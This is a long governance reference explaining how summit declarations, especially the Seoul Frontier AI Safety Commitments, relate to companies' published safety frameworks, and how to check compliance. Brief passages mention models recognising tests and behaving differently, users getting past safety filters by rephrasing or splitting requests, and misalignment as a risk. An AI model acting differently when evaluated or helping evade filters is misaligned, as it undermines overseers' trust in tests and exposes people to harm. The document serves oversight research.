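# Tracing how multilateral AI safety declarations become internal lab procedures

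## The declarations and the company documents that answer them

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made a series of declarations on the safety of frontier AI, which means general-purpose AI models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Most of the declarations came out of four international summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). All are voluntary, and a company that ignores one it has signed faces no penalty under the declaration itself. The effect of a signature therefore depends on whether the company writes a policy, gives someone the job of applying it, runs the tests and holds a model back when the results are bad.

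The summits produced separate texts for states and for companies. Tracing a promise starts with finding the text that the company itself signed.

### States and companies signed different texts

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1–2 November 2023, and New Zealand joined the following October, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. The governments declared that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They encouraged, but did not require, developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and limit harmful capabilities. The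 text sets no deadline, lists no companies and requires no company to produce a document.

On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other firms in a separate session to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among the countries. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a review of the summits from the think tank Carnegie India, describes the result as an agreement on state-led testing of next-generation models before deployment. The British government also told Parliament that it had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit.

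On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, the G7 issued the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for AI developers that came from a process Japan began during its G7 presidency. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy texts, has the full text under the title *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The code's eleven actions include testing at several checkpoints, publishing a transparency report for every significant new release, and disclosing the developer's risk management policies. The G7 named dangers to test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It did not ask developers to state in advance what level of danger would be unacceptable.

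At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), eight voluntary undertakings numbered I to VIII. The one with a deadline was to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, by the next summit in France, as the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows. Each company was to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Besides the large American developers, the signatories named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added further organisations on 7 February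 2025, just before the Paris deadline, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's copy dates from September 2024 and has only the original sixteen names, so anyone checking whether a company signed needs a dated list.

States agreed to their own texts during the same two days. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, available in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Companies had also agreed to work on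 thresholds by the same deadline. China joined neither state text, although one of its companies signed the commitments.

Some signatories had less to do than others. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before it signed, and its vice-president of global affairs pointed to the framework in a comment that the UK government published with the announcement. The promise cannot have caused OpenAI to adopt a framework it already had, so dates matter in any claim that a declaration changed what a company does.

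The Paris summit mattered to the companies mainly as a deadline. Singh and colleagues write that nearly sixty countries endorsed a statement there on sustainability, human rights and inclusivity, and that the US and the UK declined to sign it.

A year later, in New Delhi, governments wanted something different from companies. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration: 90 countries, including the US, the UK and China, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The declaration refers to "secure and trusted AI" and never uses the word "safety". In it, the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

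Companies made two promises of their own in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help policymakers study the effects on jobs and productivity, and they would strengthen the testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. Seven of the companies named in *The Big Picture*, a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither promise contains a threshold or a duty to hold back a dangerous model. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that people had discussed such dangers "in the corridors with greater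 urgency than ever" without getting them into the official outcome.

Of the summit texts, the Seoul commitments still contain the most for companies to carry out on severe risk. The US administration and leading AI companies reached the White House accord of September 2026 outside the summit series, whose next meeting is in Geneva in 2027.

### What the company documents contain

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so a model can fall outside the definition once stronger ones appear, even if it has not changed. The companies' definition at Seoul covers only general-purpose models and systems, whereas governments at Bletchley had also included certain narrow AI systems that could cause harm.

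To illustrate the other terms, suppose a company is finishing a model with extensive knowledge of biology.

A company's safety framework is its published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Under Meta's framework as of late 2025, the company releases moderate-risk models with appropriate protections, does not release high-risk models, and stops developing critical-risk models. This summary comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a mandate from the Bletchley summit and to which over 100 experts contributed.

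A capability threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For the biology model, it might be the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making and using a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues call the rule attached to a threshold an "if-then commitment": if the model can do this, then the company will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use.

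An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, used here to measure how close the model is to the threshold. The company might ask the model how to fix failed laboratory work with viruses and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. It might also ask people to attack the model by trying to get forbidden help from it, which the industry calls red-teaming.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as a filter that blocks requests for pathogen recipes. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft is also a safeguard, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

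Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Bengio and colleagues note that users sometimes get harmful answers despite filters by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The chance that someone gets help with a weapon this way is part of the biology model's residual risk. Some companies describe the risk they will accept in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If a rival's model already gives the same help, the biology model could have a large residual risk and a marginal risk close to zero. Readers of a release rule therefore need to know which kind of risk the company means.

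A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its abilities, test results and safeguards. The card for the biology model might give the model's score on the virology questions, describe the filter and state how often the attackers got past it.

A similar case occurred in 2025, when several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show it to be over a threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developers then applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

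### From the promise to the release, and the evidence on the way

When a declaration changes company practice, the company writes a policy, assigns people and resources, runs tests, decides on release, and later revises the policy. For example, the maker of the biology model promises at Seoul to set thresholds, then writes one about novices and weapons into its framework. Someone must then be responsible for that threshold and have enough staff and computing time to test models against it. The tests are part of an evaluation gate, a point in development or release that a model may pass only after specified tests and a recorded decision. An executive or a committee makes the decision. Months later, the company may rewrite the threshold because of what it learned from the tests or what its competitors did.

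The promise can fail at any of these points while everything before it looks sound. A clear threshold is worth little if nobody runs the test, and a careful test is worth little if executives have already settled the launch date. Each step leaves some public evidence:

| Step | Public evidence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Official text and dated list of signatories | Whether a signatory changed anything |
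| Company policy | Safety framework | Whether staff follow it |
| People and resources | Passages on roles in the framework; company reports under the Hiroshima code | Whether the responsible person can stop a launch, and with what staff and budget |
| Tests | System card; reports by outside evaluators | Results the company chose not to publish; dangers the tests missed |
| Release decision | System card; launch announcement; the release itself | The arguments inside the company; most decisions to hold a model back |
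| Later revision | Successive versions of the framework; the company's stated reasons | Reasons the company did not state |

Companies write most of these documents about themselves, and there may be little checking, as with the Hiroshima code. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both 2025 and 2026, so a reader can compare each company's two reports. But the OECD states that it does not review, screen or verify submissions, and that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code, so a listing shows only that an organisation filed a report. The organisations listed range from the largest AI developers to a preparatory school in Korea.

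System cards contain more because they include test results, though the company usually picks the tests and decides which results to publish. Even a full and honest card has limits. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it, and that a red team's failure to find a danger does not mean the danger is small, especially when the team had little time or access. Companies publish a card when they release a model, but internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often starts earlier. A model that is never released to the public may never get a card.

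The release decision is even less well documented. A launch shows that the company went ahead and suggests that it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such judgements before release.

Omissions from company documents are also hard to interpret. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but it should still share more with trusted parties such as its home government. A missing test result could therefore mean that nobody ran the test or that the company gave the result only to a government institute.

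A company's safety framework is the best available evidence of what the company promised, because the company chose the words and outsiders can hold it to them, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company did. Admissions deserve more weight than reassurances, because a developer that says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability takes on extra work and invites awkward questions. However, such an admission also advertises how capable the model is.

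Evidence from sources other than the companies is scarcer, and comes from government testing institutes, independent evaluators, incident reports and sometimes whistleblowers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that outside assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks were still limited, partly because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce and no standard external audit existed. An outside account of a model is most useful when compared with the company's own account of the same model at the same date, because a later version of the model or the framework may differ on the point in dispute.

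## Breaking a declaration into duties that can be checked

One sentence in a declaration can contain several promises of different strength. Checking a company against the Seoul commitments means separating these promises and identifying who promised to do what, by when, and which words let the company do less.

The text held by AGORA groups the eight commitments under three outcomes. Commitments I to V concern assessing and managing risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. The main duty in each commitment is worded with "will", but many of the details use "should", which normally marks an expectation rather than a promise.

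Some promises, such as the duty to publish a safety framework by the French summit, are in the unnumbered preamble. The companies also affirmed eight existing good practices, including red-teaming for severe threats, encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws, and publicly reporting what their models can do and where people should not use them. That last practice is the closest the commitments come to requiring a system card.

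The preamble also allows companies to change their approach to all eight commitments as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company can therefore loosen a threshold and still comply if it explains the change publicly. An unannounced change would be a breach, and anyone who had kept the old version of the framework could prove it.

### Commitments I to III: assessing risk and setting limits

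Under commitment I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models across their lifecycle. The assessment before deployment is a firm duty, but assessments before and during training are due only "as appropriate", as is the use of results from independent evaluators and governments. Good evidence would be an assessment that names the model version, covers its safeguards and intended use, and is dated before the release. A system card published on launch day is weaker evidence, because the company may have decided to launch before it finished the tests.

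The companies did not define deployment. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it regrettable that the text does not mention internal deployment, since much of the risk may come from companies using their own models to develop AI. On a narrow reading, a company could use a model internally for months, assess it a week before public release and still meet the firm part of commitment I. The phrase "across the AI lifecycle" supports a stricter reading but does not require it.

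Commitment II contains two main duties. A company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and it assesses whether a model has crossed or is approaching them. The framework is the evidence for the thresholds, and test results are the evidence for the assessment. The companies added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a threshold too vague to test does not meet the commitment, even if the company published it on time.

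Companies should also explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A reader can easily check whether a framework does both. Companies should take input from trusted actors too, including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where they are headquartered. This is harder to confirm unless the company or the government discloses who took part.

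The law firm Freshfields interprets the text as letting each company decide which risks are intolerable. A clause saying that thresholds should align with relevant international agreements might have limited this freedom. But governments had not yet set the shared thresholds they planned at Seoul, so companies had nothing specific to align with when they signed.

Commitment III requires a company to explain in writing how it will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights, to keep risks within its thresholds. A framework that matches each threshold to particular safeguards meets this duty even if nobody has built them yet. Evidence that the safeguards exist and work has to come from elsewhere, such as test attacks on a filter or a security audit. The companies promised "robust" security controls without defining the word, so a framework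 is easier to check if it describes the kind of thief its controls should stop.

### Commitment IV: the promise to stop

Commitment IV is the one that could prevent a release. It combines a written process, a judgement of residual risk and a promise not to develop or deploy the model.

The written process covers what the company intends to do if a model's risks reach a threshold. Anyone can check whether the framework gives a sequence of actions: who receives the test result, what work stops, which safeguards the company adds and who may restart the work. The companies promised an "explicit" process, so a statement that they will take suitable measures is not enough. The word "intend" weakens the duty a little, because a company that departs from its process can say it had intended to follow it.

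The process must allow further development and deployment only if the company assesses that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. An outsider can confirm that the company made this judgement by seeing a dated record of it, with reasons, from before the release, but would need the underlying tests to evaluate it. The judgement also requires the company to predict how people will use and attack the model after release.

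Comparing residual risk with a threshold is awkward when the threshold describes an ability. Suppose the threshold for the biology model from the previous section is the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a weapon, and the model has that ability. A filter makes the help harder to get but leaves the ability in the model. The company has to state how much help may still get through before it can call the residual risk acceptable. If the framework doesn't include that limit, nobody can check the company's conclusion.

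Finally, "in the extreme", companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot apply safeguards that keep its risks below the thresholds. The promise takes effect only when a company has set a threshold, found that the model reaches it and concluded that no safeguard will bring the risk back down. Commitment IV leaves these decisions to the company alone and does not require it to tell anyone that it considered stopping. The companies also left "cannot" undefined, so it is unclear whether a company "cannot" apply a safeguard that is possible but too slow for the launch date or too expensive.

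If testers get past the biology model's filter in three of 100 attempts, and the company judges the residual risk acceptable and releases the model, it has still kept commitment IV, because it promised to act on its own assessment. A virologist who thinks three is far too many could show a breach only by finding that the company had no written process, made no assessment, or went ahead after its own assessment put the risk at or above the threshold.

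If the framework had ruled out release whenever testers succeeded more than once in 100 attempts, the company would still have chosen the number, but anyone who saw the three successes could tell that it had breached the framework.

### Commitments V to VIII: resources and openness

Commitment V is the loosest of the eight. Companies promised to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out commitments I to IV but specified no amount, baseline or date, so almost any spending would satisfy it. Relevant evidence includes new test methods the company has published, its contributions to international standards, and yearly growth in its evaluation staff.

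Under commitment VI, companies adhere to commitments I to V, keep their internal governance under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* labels both V and VI "too meta to evaluate". That is fair for V but too pessimistic for VI. The company decides what resources are sufficient, but it can disclose whether a particular post exists and whether its holder has any staff, and others can confirm those facts.

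Commitment VI also suggests that a company must follow the plans it publishes under III and IV, because the company promises to adhere to those commitments. Without VI, it could argue that III and IV oblige it only to publish plans. Commitment VIII supports the stricter reading because it refers to each company's adherence to its framework.

Commitment VII commits companies to being publicly transparent about how they implement Commitments I to VI. Each company judges for itself whether a disclosure falls under the exception for sensitive commercial information. The best evidence of compliance would be a report that marks each omission, gives the reason and names the government body that received the full version. That body could then confirm receipt. However, the commitment is only that companies "should" share information with governments, "as appropriate".

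Under commitment VIII, a company explains how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks of its models, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company that involves no outsiders can meet the duty by saying so. The commitment is therefore a weak promise of outside scrutiny, but it is easy to check because a company breaches it only by giving no explanation. The company should answer separately for each of the three assessments, since it may pay outside experts to attack its models but let no outsider examine whether it follows its framework.

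### Five questions for every duty

In the UK government's announcement, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, however, says that people were paying almost no attention to the content of existing frameworks or to whether companies followed them, and might not notice if a company published a meaningless one.

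This reference's working method is to apply the five questions below to one duty at a time rather than to a whole framework. The questions are not part of the Seoul text.

1. **Is it in the policy?** Find the passage and the date of the version. An executive's remark in an interview does not count, because the company can abandon it without revising anything.
2. **Is someone responsible?** Look for a post or committee with authority over this particular duty. "The company will" identifies nobody.
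3. **Is there a test or trigger?** Staff need some way to know that the duty now applies, such as a score, a date, an amount of computing power used in training or a reported incident.
4. **Is there a record of its use?** This means a test report, decision or log entry about a particular model, not a description of what usually happens.
5. **Has an outsider confirmed it?** The outsider must have seen enough to be able to contradict the company.

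Each answer should be yes, no or not known, with the document that supports it. "Not known" is a separate answer because much of the evidence is private. Recording these cases as no would imply breaches that nobody has shown, and recording them as yes would mean accepting companies' claims without verification.

The duty to protect model weights is one example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It found that all three call for securing model weights when a model approaches a capability threshold. This shows that each company has a written policy and a trigger for applying it. It does not show who runs security at each company, whether anyone tightened it when a model approached a threshold, or whether an auditor checked.

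Outsiders can most easily confirm that a company has met a duty when they are supposed to receive something from it. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute could tell whether it had access, but most of the Seoul duties take place entirely inside the company, so no outsider notices when the company fails to carry them out.

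### The Dumfries House Principles as a contrast

In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, continued the work in confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose staff contributed.

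*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, gives the wording of all ten principles. Several concern control: prudence at the frontier is common sense, power should not be unaccountable, human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate", and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Others concern AI's purpose: it is an engine of human progress, it must serve people and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should expand fulfilling work and education. The remaining principle applies the others to the physical world as well as the digital.

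LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, points out that the principles' binding force is unclear. Citing the BBC, LaCasse calls the companies signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories, and the Ditchley Foundation refers only to participants and contributors. The foundation also says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles therefore create no legal duty, and it is uncertain whether any company has even made a promise.

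Three of the principles have a rough counterpart in the Seoul commitments, where the wording is much easier to check:

| Dumfries House principle | Nearest Seoul commitment | What the Seoul wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | IV | A written process and a condition for not developing or deploying |
| Power should not be unaccountable | VI | Roles, responsibilities and resources inside each company |
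| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | VII | What to be transparent about, and the grounds for withholding it |

The Seoul text is easier to check because it lists companies, actions for them to take, a document to produce and a deadline. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" has none of these. Penalties do not explain the difference, since neither text has any. The prudence sentence could be rewritten as a duty: "By 1 June, each company listed below will publish the conditions under which it would delay a release." That would still be voluntary, but on 2 June anyone could see which companies had kept it. The White House accord also has dated tasks, though LaCasse notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

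Some of the detail beneath the ten headings is more concrete. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on Politico, describes practical implications under each principle. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. An outsider could check whether a hospital or court offers such an appeal. But the hospital or court would have to provide it, so the check would reveal little about the company that built the model.

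The King said he hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). In the foundation's announcement, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, described what that would involve: clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring as the system changes, and the means to intervene when something goes wrong. A company that wrote these into its policy would start to answer the questions about responsibility and triggers.

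### Showing that a declaration caused a procedure

A company can pass all five questions even if the declaration made no difference. METR notes that three of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already released detailed policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the month of the summit. The UK government acknowledged this in its announcement by asking companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

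The declaration partly copied what these companies were doing. METR lists elements common to the three frameworks, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting, and policy updates. All of these have counterparts in the Seoul text. METR made its comparison after the summit, so a careful check should use the first version of each framework.

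Other parts of the Seoul text, such as input from home governments on thresholds, have no counterpart on METR's list. These are better places to look for the text's influence, because a company that added such a provision after May 2024 is less likely to have taken it from its own earlier policy or a rival's.

Dates can rule out influence more reliably than they can prove it, but even ruling it out is uncertain because the negotiations before a summit can have an effect before anyone signs. Google DeepMind's framework appeared so soon before the Seoul summit that the summit may have influenced its timing or content, though the dates alone cannot show this. The British government's encouragement before the Bletchley summit could also have had some influence on the earliest frameworks, even though Seoul had none.

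The other thirteen original signatories are more informative, because they had no detailed policy when they signed. Their comments in the UK government's announcement give a rough baseline. Meta's Nick Clegg mentioned a new open-source model and safety tools but not a framework. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing the company's safety framework at the French summit. If a company with no earlier policy publishes one shortly before the deadline, that is consistent with influence from Seoul, especially if it announced the plan when it signed.

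Comparing signatories with similar developers that did not sign helps test whether signing led a company to publish its framework. If the non-signatories published no frameworks over the same months, the signature becomes a more likely cause. If they did publish frameworks, the explanation may be pressure from customers, imitation of competitors or new law, such as the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Even a clear difference between the groups could mislead, because companies that were already planning a framework had less to lose by signing. This is a particular problem for the organisations that signed just before the Paris summit, since one earlier decision could have led to both the signature and the framework.

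Wording can help separate these explanations. A late adopter that writes of "intolerable" risk, explains the role of its home government and cites the Seoul commitments has probably worked from the Seoul text. One that uses numbered safety levels like Anthropic's may have learned more from Anthropic. Shared language is evidence about who wrote the document and what they had read, but a company can describe its existing practice in the words of a declaration without changing what its staff do.

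To show that a commitment changed a procedure, an investigator needs evidence from the time of the change: a new staff position, an added test or a delayed release, with a record that gives the commitment as the reason. A company's later statement that it acted because of the Seoul summit is weaker evidence, since the company gains credit by saying so. The investigator also has to ask what the company would have done without the declaration, which can't be fully established from documents.

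The Seoul commitments may have influenced companies that already had frameworks in a different way. OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the commitments as a step toward "broader implementation" of practices like OpenAI's, which is a claim about their effect on other companies. They could still have made OpenAI's own framework harder to abandon, because a company that weakens its approach now owes the public an explanation. Evidence of this would be a provision that OpenAI considered dropping but kept because of the commitments, and such decisions rarely become public.

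## Finding out who published a framework and what it commits them to

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check, because it had a deadline and should have produced a public document. People still miscount how many companies published one, usually because they compare the companies on one list with the signatories on another.

### Counting the signatories

Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI brought the total to twenty on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company documents, listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised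 its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI.

| Signatories | Framework | Partial document | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed May 2024 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Joined February 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

The often repeated figure "12 of 16" combines the 12 in the bottom row with the 16 in the top row. The twelve include Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen. This error raises the compliance rate to 75%. The correct rate is 60% for all signatories, or about 63% for the original sixteen.

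Anyone counting which companies kept the commitment also has to decide how to classify the partial documents from IBM and Samsung. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, say that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment, which groups IBM and Samsung with the six that published nothing. That is the better reading for IBM, because the companies promised a framework for severe risks and IBM published a summary of its general governance. Samsung's case is less clear, because models small enough to run on a device may not be frontier models. It is more careful to report the two separately, as METR does.

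### Who met the deadline, and who has published since

A copy of METR's index from March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, already lists the same twelve companies, but marks xAI's document as a draft. At most eleven of the twenty companies therefore had a finished framework by the deadline, and at most nine of the original sixteen. The true figures could be lower, since some of the listed documents may have appeared after the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study of all twelve documents, notes that xAI's final version, released in August 2025, omits the specific capability thresholds in the draft. It makes sense to count xAI as late, because a company can disown a draft without breaking any policy.

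The timing suggests that the deadline mattered to some companies. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. If the total was twelve, no more than five companies had one in January, and at least seven published between then and METR's March list. METR's December list, from ten months after the deadline, still has the same twelve companies, although xAI had replaced its draft with a final version by then.

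The evidence for 2026 covers fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers, seven of which had signed at Seoul, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of those seven, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none sixteen months after the deadline. The index leaves out the other four companies that had published nothing, as well as IBM and Samsung. Between 12 and 18 of the 20 companies therefore had frameworks in June 2026, assuming none had withdrawn theirs. An exact figure for late 2026 would require checking each of the eight companies without a confirmed framework.

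Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot read, because it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Submitting a framework to the Office would help the regulator but would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

### What the twelve documents contain

Publication is only a partial answer to the first of the five questions in the previous section, and it doesn't answer the other four. A company can publish a framework on time but leave out the most important duties.

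METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and looked for nine common elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. All but Naver's cover the security of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models. Eight give conditions for halting development. Seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. A company that doesn't do this could underestimate the danger.

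Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are the only six whose frameworks contain thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment, which are the central duties in commitments II and IV. This stricter test lowers the count from twelve of the twenty companies to six. A missing element does not prove a breach. For example, the Seoul text commits companies to define thresholds of intolerable risk, which a company could do without describing a capability.

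The frameworks also cover different dangers. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's adds radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and largely omits the catastrophic risks in the others.

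METR records only whether an element is present, which is an easy test to pass. It counts xAI as having thresholds, although xAI's framework describes measures that the company "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, applied a much stricter test. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks; analysing them, which includes setting thresholds; treating them with safeguards; and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

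A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary provision, on each criterion. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published a reason for each score, so a company or a critic can dispute it.

The table shows these scores beside how many of METR's elements each framework contains. The bottom row shows the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

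| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | Overall score | Identifying risk | Analysing risk | Treating risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
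| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | – | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provisions combined | – | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Microsoft's framework has every element on METR's list and still scores 18%, which shows that a framework can address a subject without committing to anything specific about it.

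Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest dimension because ten of the twelve companies score below 22% and even the best provisions combined reach only 39%. The median for identifying risks, however, is a point lower. No company states the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. None scores above 10% for measurable limits on how often a safeguard against misuse may fail, such as the limit of one successful attack in 100 suggested earlier for the biology model.

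There are large gaps in the other dimensions too. No company scores above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. The median score is 6% for measures that would give positive evidence against a loss of control over a model. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit, and none promises not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI share the highest score, 50%, for promising to halt work when safeguards fall short.

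These scores rate only the text of each framework, so a company with strict internal practice would do badly if its public document were thin, while a detailed document would score well even if the company ignored it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and give the example of xAI releasing Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. They also did not judge whether a provision was any good, so a capability threshold set far too high could still earn full marks. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is a reason to read G42's scores alongside the published explanations.

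### Whether aviation and nuclear power are a fair yardstick

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal for AI risk management that drew on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They warn that the low scores "may be natural" for such a young field, and describe the benchmark as an aspiration that may not be achievable today. They use it because regulators, investors and the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. They also argue that AI developers may have less room to learn from accidents, since some harms could be irreversible.

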